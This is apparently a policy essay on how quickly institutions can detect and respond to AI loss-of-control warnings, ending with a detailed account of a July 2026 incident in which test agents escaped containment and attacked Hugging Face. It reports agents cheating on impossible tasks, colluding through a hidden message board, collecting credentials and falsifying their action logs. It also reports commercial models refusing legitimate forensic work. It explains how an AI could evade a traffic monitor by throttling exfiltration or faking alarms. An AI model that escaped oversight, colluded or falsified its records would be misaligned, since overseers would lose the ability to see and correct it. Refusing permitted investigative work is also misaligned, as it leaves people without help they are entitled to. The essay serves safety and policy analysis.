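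Deliberation makes it harder to seize power under cover of an emergency. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire at the German parliament, President Hindenburg signed a decree at Hitler's request that suspended basic civil liberties. It remained in force until the Nazi regime fell. After the 2005 London bombings, by contrast, the British government wanted to hold terrorism suspects for up to 90 days without charge, but Parliament allowed 28. An AI emergency might be especially easy for leaders to abuse, because few outsiders could check the evidence.

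### The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. Within hours, the patrol's commander, Captain John Herrick, warned that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports. He suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes anyway and asked Congress for a resolution.

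The House debated the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution for 40 minutes. Congress passed it on 7 August 1964, by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. The resolution supported "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression, and President Johnson used it as authority for a full-scale war in Vietnam. A National Security Agency study, released in 2005, concluded that the second of the two reported attacks that led to the resolution never happened. Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971, after more than 50,000 Americans had died in the war.

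The quick vote brought no military advantage. The air strikes took place two days before it, and the first American combat battalions did not land in Vietnam until March 1965. Congress could have spent six months on hearings and still decided before they arrived. Officials had drafted a resolution in May, before either incident, which made the haste easier. A longer debate might not have helped, because the administration assured Congress that the second attack was certain and did not disclose Herrick's doubts. But hearings would have given members a chance to question Herrick and examine the ships' logs.

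### Measuring the trade-off between speed and accuracy

Some delay is unavoidable because gathering the evidence needed to be more certain takes time. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for determining how much evidence a given level of certainty requires. Investigators using it review the evidence after each observation, then raise an alarm, close the case or keep watching.

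Suppose they measure how much data leaves a company's network each day, because an AI system there may be copying itself out. Daily traffic varies around its normal average in a bell curve. If the system is copying itself, the average rises by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much the readings vary. For each day's reading, the investigators calculate a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the reading if the threat is real ÷ probability of the reading if it is not

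A reading two standard deviations above normal is about 4.5 times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not. The investigators take the natural logarithm of each such ratio, which measures the evidence in nats, and keep a running total. In this example, a day's evidence is the reading, in standard deviations above normal, minus 0.5. The total therefore rises by an average of 0.5 nats a day if the threat is real and falls by the same amount if it is not.

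Two thresholds tell them when to stop:

- Raise the alarm when the total reaches ln((1 − miss rate) ÷ false alarm rate).
- Close the case when the total falls to ln(miss rate ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)).

The miss rate is the chance of closing the case when the threat is real, and the false alarm rate is the chance of raising the alarm when there is no threat. With a 5 per cent miss rate and a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate, the thresholds are 6.86 and −2.99. If the investigators accept a 10 per cent false alarm rate, the thresholds become 2.25 and −2.89.

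Readings of 1.2, 0.4, 2.1 and 1.5 on four successive days would add 0.7, −0.1, 1.6 and 1.0 nats. The total of 3.2 nats would trigger an alarm under the looser rule but is less than half of what the stricter rule requires.

If the threat is real, the average time to a decision is:

average number of observations ≈ ((1 − miss rate) × upper threshold + miss rate × lower threshold) ÷ nats per observation

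The top of the fraction is the average total at the end, and dividing it by the average daily gain gives the number of days. This step uses Wald's lemma, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average sample number* describes as very useful for such calculations. For the stricter rule, the formula gives (0.95 × 6.86 − 0.05 × 2.99) ÷ 0.5, or about 13 days.

| False alarm rate | Alarm threshold (nats) | Average days if the threat is real | Average days if it is not |
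|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.86 | 13 | 6 |
| 1% | 4.55 | 8 | 6 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 4 | 5 |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer takes only about three times as long. The figures are approximate because the total usually jumps a little past a threshold, so a real test takes slightly longer and makes slightly fewer errors.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. A better-organised committee therefore cannot beat these averages with the same evidence and accuracy, but it could get better evidence. Readings worth one nat each would halve the wait, and hourly readings could turn 13 days into 13 hours if each hour brought fresh information. Repeated reports from one source may add very little. In the Gulf of Tonkin, the destroyers reported more than 20 torpedoes, but the reports were not independent evidence because they came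 from the same sonar operators working in the same bad conditions.

### Choosing a threshold for an AI threat

Suppose the warning window is 12 days and a shutdown takes five days to carry out. A typical response would finish on day 18 under the stricter rule, which is too late, and on day 9 under the looser rule.

The looser rule produces far more false alarms. If investigators examine 1,000 suspicious cases a year and 10 are real, either rule catches nine or ten of them, but the stricter rule produces about one false alarm and the looser rule about 99. Roughly ten in eleven of the looser rule's alarms would therefore be false. That might be acceptable if each alarm froze one account for a day, but it would be intolerable if each one shut down a country's data centres.

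Investigators can use both thresholds on the same running total. They could freeze the account at 2.25 nats, after about four days, and order a full shutdown only at 6.86 nats. The freeze does little harm if the threat is false, and could allow time for the stricter test if the threat is real.

### When the adversary shapes the evidence

Wald's error rates hold only if the readings behave as the investigators assume, and an AI system that knew about the monitoring could change the readings. If it sent only half as much extra data each day, the investigators' total would no longer tend to rise or fall. By the same approximations, they would take about 21 days on average to reach a decision under the stricter rule, and they would wrongly close the case about 70 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. If the system kept total traffic at its normal level, they would miss it 99.9 per cent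 of the time. However, sending half as much extra data would make the copying take twice as long.

An adversary could also cause false alarms, perhaps to get a rival system shut down or to teach staff to ignore warnings. A low threshold makes this easier. One faked reading three standard deviations above normal adds 2.5 nats, enough to trigger the looser rule in a day, while the stricter rule requires three such readings in a row.

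Waiting for more readings does not help if the adversary controls their source, so investigators need evidence that it cannot easily alter. Statisticians later showed that a version of Wald's test could have helped identify Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients, well before he was caught. Shipman could falsify medical records but not hide how many of his patients had died. For an AI system, the equivalent might be electricity meters or network records that another company keeps on equipment the system cannot reach. Consulting the people who hold such records takes time, but it can reveal deception that more readings from the original source would miss.

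## The time between a detectable warning and an irreversible loss of control

The investigators in the monitoring example had 12 days before the harm became permanent. Nobody knows how much time would pass between a detectable warning and a real, irreversible loss of control, and serious estimates range from none to several decades. People disagree about how quickly AI will improve, what counts as a warning, and when a loss of control becomes irreversible.

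### When a warning becomes detectable

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which signs would give the best warning. Researchers have identified signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models. If those count as warnings, the period between warning and irreversible loss of control had begun by 2025. That period might last only hours if a warning has to come from a system that is actually escaping.

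Early warning signs leave more time to respond, but they are vague. If a model lies to its supervisor in a test, the result doesn't show which future system will be dangerous, or when. A system copying itself onto rented servers is a much clearer sign, but it leaves much less time.

The government's time to respond also depends on who can see the warning, since a company that takes a month to report it uses up a month of that time. Somani and colleagues report that detection relies on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer, with few checks by independent evaluators. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. When someone downloads and modifies an open model, there may be no one else monitoring it.

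### When it is too late

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the important date is when people lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk, which could come years before any AI system holds power. In one of his examples, a company has safely contained a superhuman system, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals. Rival companies are about to build and release their own, and there is no time left to persuade them not to. In another, AI systems good at little except persuasion have made politics so tribal that no government will take the danger seriously.

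In the persuasion example, a government could still cut the power to every data centre, so the physical point of no return, after which no available human action would restore control, has not arrived. Kokotajlo's date has already passed, because no government will choose to cut the power. His date is a better guide to humanity's chances, but it is very hard to identify because political opinion can change overnight, as it did after Pearl Harbor.

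Loss of control may also have no single date. Kokotajlo allows that control could be lost gradually over several years and that this may already have begun. If the chance of regaining control fell steadily from 90 per cent to 10 per cent over a decade, any deadline within that decade would be arbitrary. A government could still reason about the effect of delay, since each year would lower the chance by eight percentage points.

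Definitions of loss of control differ on whether people can recover from it. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rated 12 published scenarios by how severely they harm people and how hard they are to stop. They use "deviation" for events that do some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction.

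People can also delay the point of no return. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher recommends power stations that humans can physically shut down and autonomous machines whose hardware requires cryptographic authorisation. An AI system blocked by such barriers would have to do more before its control became permanent, which would give people longer to stop it.

### Fast, slow and gradual change

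Bostrom's 2014 book introduced the standard vocabulary for the speed of takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff would leave people almost no time to deliberate. In a moderate takeoff they could use existing institutions but would not have time to build new ones, while a slow takeoff would give politics time to adapt. He expected that a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive.

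The terms have since changed meaning. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a "slow" takeoff as one that transforms the world within years. Cotra measures takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, happen in one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers.

On the fast view, AI systems improve AI research for some months while little changes outside the computer industry. The resulting superintelligence then takes months or even days to develop technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, AI cannot improve itself so quickly without also automating chip factories and the rest of its supply chain, so physical changes become visible before AI fully automates science. Many people who doubt that AI threatens human survival expect no takeoff, because they think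 automated research would speed up progress only modestly. If they are right, an irreversible loss of control may never happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect little usable warning. They argue that a system able to defeat humanity would have reason to behave well until it could win. Weaker systems that were not yet very dangerous might misbehave openly and give the clearest warnings, but people would fix the visible fault and carry on.

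Others expect smaller disasters before any irreversible loss of control. A "warning incident", often called a warning shot, is an alarming but survivable event that reveals a danger. With many AI systems in use, some may try to take control before they are strong enough to succeed. Gruetzemacher adds that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take a large risk instead of waiting.

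Visible incidents occurred in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). In August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, restricting internet access, beginning to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering their design. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing.

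The response was quick, but it came from one organisation dealing with a problem in its own tests. The incidents are evidence against the idea that AI systems will give no visible warning. They do not settle the dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect people to see such incidents and draw too narrow a lesson from them.

Forethought is concerned with hard decisions about many problems arriving close together, and AI takeover is only one of those problems. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The faster pace would be harmful because technology can accelerate while people do not, which Forethought compares to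 living through the last century awake for only 100 minutes a day. Crises would also overlap, so a committee that now handles one at a time might face several at once and take longer to respond to each, when it had less time to do so.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 to describe people giving up control bit by bit, without any attack. Gruetzemacher describes a similar process, "slow capture", in which critical sectors depend more and more on AI over years, human skills fade and oversight weakens. Suppose a city lets an AI system run its waterworks. In the first year, engineers could take over again within a day. Fifteen years later, most of them have retired, and the city has rebuilt the plant around controls that only the AI system can operate.

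When people gradually hand decisions over to AI systems, the warning signs are visible throughout, but no single event forces anyone to act. Each step saves money, and the people who benefit have reason to oppose reversing it. A law that took ten years to pass would still be fast enough if someone proposed it early. Depending on these systems, as people depend on electricity, is not in itself a loss of control. The danger begins when people can no longer overrule or replace them.

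### Forecasts from late 2026

Recent forecasts have moved towards faster change. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent.

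Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose, working without humans, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

These dates are sensitive to how fast AI systems are assumed to improve at judging whether a gain on a test will be worth anything in real use. AI researchers have to judge this, and the feedback they get is slow and easy to misread. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) altered the same model so that AI systems improve at this judgement only a sixth as fast. AI that surpasses top human experts then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. This 20-month delay is slightly longer than an average EU law takes from proposal to signature.

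A very capable AI system could remain under supervision, so a forecast of ability does not by itself predict a loss of control. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This well-informed group changed its forecast substantially in three months, which matters even to people who think the systems will be safe. A government planning around the August forecast would have been working from outdated expectations by November.

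### Counting the window in doublings

A simple model connects the pace of AI progress to the warning window:

warning window = doubling time of capability × number of doublings between the first detectable sign and the point of no return

Suppose the first sign appears when AI agents can carry out projects that would take a person one month, and control becomes impossible to regain once that length has doubled four times, to 16 months.

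| Doubling time | Window with four doublings | Time left if everyone misses the first three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 1 month | 4 months | 1 month |
| 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |

An average EU law could go from proposal to signature within the 24-month window, but not the 16-month one. At a doubling time of two weeks, legislators who missed the first three doublings would have about as much time left as Congress took to write and pass its pandemic relief law in 2020.

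The best-known measure of AI doubling times is METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and that Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. At those rates, four doublings would take 16 to 18 months.

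The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's estimated horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. If the true horizons were 2.3 times longer than estimated, models would have crossed any warning threshold 1.2 doublings before anyone noticed, or nearly five months at a doubling time of four months.

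In the model, every doubling takes equally long, which is doubtful if AI is speeding up AI research. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The four doublings then take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, so the window is just over 11 months instead of 24. Acceleration also makes a late start more harmful, because missing the first three doublings leaves only about three weeks, a fifteenth of the window instead of a quarter.

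The number of doublings is mostly a guess. It depends on what AI systems can do, what people let them do, and how well people defend themselves. A company that refused to let its agents manage their own servers might add a doubling or two without slowing AI progress. Time horizons also come mainly from software tasks, and may be a poor measure of a system's ability to deceive a government.

The formula describes a danger that grows from one generation of models to the next. It doesn't cover an attack by an existing system, such as the one copying itself onto rented servers, where the length of the window depends on how fast the system acts. A government could be two years into the longer window when an attack opens another that lasts a weekend.

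### Signs that are getting harder to see

Missing the early doublings leaves less time to respond, so it matters whether AI systems are becoming easier or harder to oversee. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report based partly on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. It describes ways each could get worse.

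Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make it possible to catch a model misbehaving. By December, many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Developers typically have one AI model check another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). These checks catch less if a model can plan without writing anything down, or can control what it writes.

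In OpenAI research titled *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) reports that better basic training improves models' ability to reason without written steps, and that some later training can increase their control over the steps they do write. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but their growth suggests that written reasoning will become less informative as models grow more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring what models can do is also getting harder.

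These trends make it risky to rely on catching a warning sign later. If monitors had a 50 per cent chance of noticing a problem during each of four doublings, they would notice it in 94 per cent of cases. If the chance instead fell from 50 per cent to 30, then 20, then 10, they would notice it in only 75 per cent of cases, and two-thirds of those detections would come in the first doubling.

Tighter containment is only a partial answer, because blocking known escape routes gives no warning when an agent finds another one. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories quickly tightened containment after the incidents of summer 2026, while the ability to detect loss of control lagged behind what AI systems can do.

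### Why people may not believe a warning

Two honest officials can see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, because they started with different expectations. By the rule for updating probabilities:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose officials find a log file that an escaping AI system is 20 times as likely to produce as one that is not escaping. An official who had put the chance of an escape at 20 per cent would now put it at 83 per cent. One who had put it at 1 per cent would now put it at 17 per cent, and might reasonably refuse to shut anything down. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise that official's estimate to 80 per cent, but it might take months to arrive if such evidence comes only from tests of each new generation of models.

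Warning signs usually have more ordinary explanations as well. If a model behaves badly in a test, critics can say the test was artificial. If something goes wrong on a real network, a criminal or a foreign government is a more familiar suspect.

Earlier alarms can also reduce people's trust. Stix and colleagues warn that, without a usable definition of loss of control, people may "cry wolf" over events that fall short of it, which encourages the public to see the danger as remote and speculative. Survivable incidents are evidence that AI systems can escape supervision, but each one that ends without much harm also makes the next seem less urgent.

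Some people have an incentive to disbelieve a warning. A company that accepted one might have to withdraw a product worth billions, and a politician might have to shut down services that voters use daily. If the warning turns out to be wrong, everyone will see the losses caused by acting on it, whereas the company or politician would have lost nothing by waiting.

### Whether governments are ready

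RAND used an exercise called Robot Insurgency to test how officials might respond (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). It ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 participants in each run and 50 in total. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the President. Seventeen were current or former government officials, 11 of whom took part in the last run, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

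Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second was set a week later, when investigators had established that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

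In the first turn, participants kept asking who had attacked, because the best responses conflicted. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise forces in case it moved on Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI system, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks, and it would be very hard to do both. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Governments can start measures like these before interpretation is complete, so that stage does not delay them.

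Participants were also unsure what to shut down. They doubted that the United States could shut down connected machines on a wide scale, and they lacked a detailed list of the infrastructure most at risk. In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the AI agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed the public's role, and neither reached agreement. Some participants thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

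The exercise is weak evidence about how long a real government would take, because RAND wrote the one-week delay into the scenario. Participants had no prepared plan, so it is unsurprising that they asked for one. The more useful result is that they got stuck trying to identify the attacker and decide which machines to switch off.

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in written plans for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and they recommend regular drills and mandatory incident reporting.

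Apollo's playbook avoids the problem of prediction by focusing on what people allow AI systems to do. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability, access and permissions that misalignment or a simple malfunction could cause a loss of control. This state could last for years without harm and then turn into a crisis within hours. They therefore recommend deciding beforehand where an AI system may work, which tools it may use and which actions it may take. A grid operator, for example, could let an AI system read the grid's sensors but not open its switches.

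Gruetzemacher concentrates on what to do after control is lost. He grades containment measures by how much they disrupt society:

| Class | Example of a measure against a hostile AI system |
|---|---|
| 0 | Isolating particular systems within one facility |
| 1 | Shutting down parts of the network or groups of data centres |
| 2 | Shutting down electricity and industrial production, at the risk of catastrophic harm |

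A response may be least disruptive just after a capable system escapes control, while it still depends on computers that people can identify. Once it has spread to consumer devices and other scattered machines, milder measures may no longer reach it. A Class 2 shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence in the threat before anyone orders one. Delay therefore makes the response more disruptive, which raises the standard of evidence and causes more delay.

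Containment also has to last until someone has removed the system for good. A hostile AI system might leave pieces of itself on ordinary devices that could reassemble when the networks came back. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, although the groups in RAND's exercise had trouble choosing a response until they knew who was attacking.

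## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the official response to it

Like the officials in RAND's exercise, the staff of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had to respond to an attack in July 2026 without knowing who was behind it. They shut out the intruder, which they recognised as an AI system, but they did not learn until 20 July that it came from OpenAI.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into software. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written on behalf of METR and the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had set up a shared message board. It also found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

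Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found the answers by cheating but believed an automatic scorer would check their methods, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check methods, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand agent transcripts, far too much to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. Some of those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators agreed with OpenAI to leave the company's detection and response out of their investigation, so the dates of OpenAI's response come mostly from its own reports.

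### From the first action to containment

The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the public internet without permission about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July. They first got into Hugging Face's internal systems at 04:38 on 11 July.

Hugging Face published a detailed chronology, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises. The agents' last action was at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. They had been inside Hugging Face's systems for just under 58 hours, most of it over a weekend. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), they gained administrator control of several groups of servers less than 13 hours after they could first run commands.

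Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July, most of the 58 hours passed before staff recognised the break-in, and they ended it less than a day later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

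Hugging Face may also have been lucky. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. The intruders' recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 1,130 on 13 July, so the attack was already fading when the lockout came. It is unclear how well the same staff would have coped with all 700 agents still at work.

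After the lockout, investigators had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an openly available model running on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

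The lockout protected Hugging Face, but agents at OpenAI kept attacking OpenAI's own research network for another six days. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Responding in five and a half hours is quick for an organisation, but the agents had taken control of one of the machines hosting their environment less than four hours after the alert.

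Counting from 8 July, OpenAI's response looks like a failure of detection. The alert took eleven and a half days to arrive, and the decision to stop the tests took a few hours. Detection therefore accounts for 98 per cent of the time, and faster decisions would have made almost no difference to the total.

OpenAI had seen warning signs before 8 July. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, and responders correctly traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded a shared system and caused an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the system.

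If the late May observation counts as the first sign, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to respond effectively, and it spent most of that time working out what the behaviour meant. Staff saw the behaviour and had the authority to stop it but didn't understand how serious it was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance.

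Stopping the June test alone would probably not have prevented the break-in, because the attack came from tests that started in July. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July, before any harm to Hugging Face. It then rebuilt the system, blocked the weakness it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. This fix was too narrow, and the agents found another way out within hours.

OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the break-in. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them.

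### Why the harm stayed small

Hugging Face found that the agents had obtained five datasets of solutions to hacking tests but had not altered the models or software it offers to the public. OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines, but it could not undo the copying of its files.

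The agents' aims did much to limit the damage. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent the cloud service a potentially destructive command, it asked for a simulation. An intruder trying to wipe data would have had more than two days to do it, and the same response would have come too late.

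The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take power, but some of their behaviour would have been useful to a system that was seeking power. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might help the group. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and succeeded at least once in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. All of these falsifications were small. If a system could falsify its records on a large scale, its actions would take longer to detect and interpret.

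### The public response

The table counts days from 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet. "Public" means everyone outside the two companies, including governments.

| Date | Day | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | About −43 | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Detection (OpenAI) |
| 27 June | −11 | OpenAI staff trace an alert to the hacking test and let it continue | Interpretation and decision (OpenAI) |
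| 5 July | −3 | OpenAI takes a compromised system offline | Implementation (OpenAI) |
| 8 July | 0 | Agents reach the internet again | – |
| 11 July | 3 | Agents break into Hugging Face | – |
| 13 July | 5 | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | Implementation (Hugging Face) |
| 16 July | 8 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | Detection (public) |
| 19 July | 11 | OpenAI receives an alert and starts stopping the tests | Detection to implementation (OpenAI) |
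| 20 July | 12 | The companies realise they are investigating the same attack | Interpretation (both companies) |
| 21 July | 13 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | Interpretation (public) |
| 23 July | 15 | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Decision begins (Congress) |
| 25 July | 17 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | Implementation (OpenAI) |
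| 24 August | 47 | Alabama announces a subpoena to OpenAI | Interpretation (states) |
| 26 August | 49 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | Interpretation (public) |
| 29 September | 83 | Companies sign the White House Accord | Decision (federal government) |
| 16 November | 131 | California sues OpenAI | Decision (state) |
| Late November | About 140 | The AI Kill Switch Act is still in committee | Decision pending (Congress) |
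| 31 December | 176 | Deadline for safety teams and auditors under the Accord | Implementation (companies) |

Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack by 16 July, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI credits any government with helping to contain it. The public learned what had happened because the companies chose to explain it, and Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail. OpenAI (2026) quickly disclosed its role, the day after discovering it, but five weeks passed before its full report described the missed signs from May and June.

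State governments began by seeking information from OpenAI. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the same month that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI took this step about six weeks after the attack, before any new law or court order required it.

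The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

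The Accord came 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first deadline falls 93 days after the Accord. Even though the agreement needed no legislation or treaty ratification, carrying it out will take longer than reaching it did. The six companies can hire auditors by the deadline and still miss signs like those of May and June, since OpenAI's own staff had direct access to the evidence and misjudged it.

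California acted later, but it is seeking a binding court order. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance", a wrong that state law already recognises. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

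Bonta could sue 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure because he relied on existing law. But filing a suit changes nothing by itself, and a contested case can take years. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings of May and June give that claim some support, although a pattern is easier to see in hindsight.

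### Whether a faster law would have helped

Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the bill then spent four months in committee. The delay is weak evidence about how fast Congress could act in a catastrophe, because the break-in was over and had killed nobody.

Even if the Act had been in force in July, it might not have applied, because as drafted it excludes structured testing and unreleased models. The agents were all taking part in a structured test. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month.

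From 13 to 20 July, nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Even with full power to order a shutdown under a broader law, a government would have had no company to send the order to, unless it was prepared to stop every large AI developer at once. Hugging Face could cut the attacker off from its servers without knowing who the attacker was. Victims can often contain an attack locally before anyone can stop it at the source.

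Hugging Face was right to end the break-in, and Congress was right to take up the matter afterwards, under Boyd's division of work between the fast and slow levels of an army. That division worked less well at OpenAI, where the people closest to events had the authority to stop the June test but let it run.

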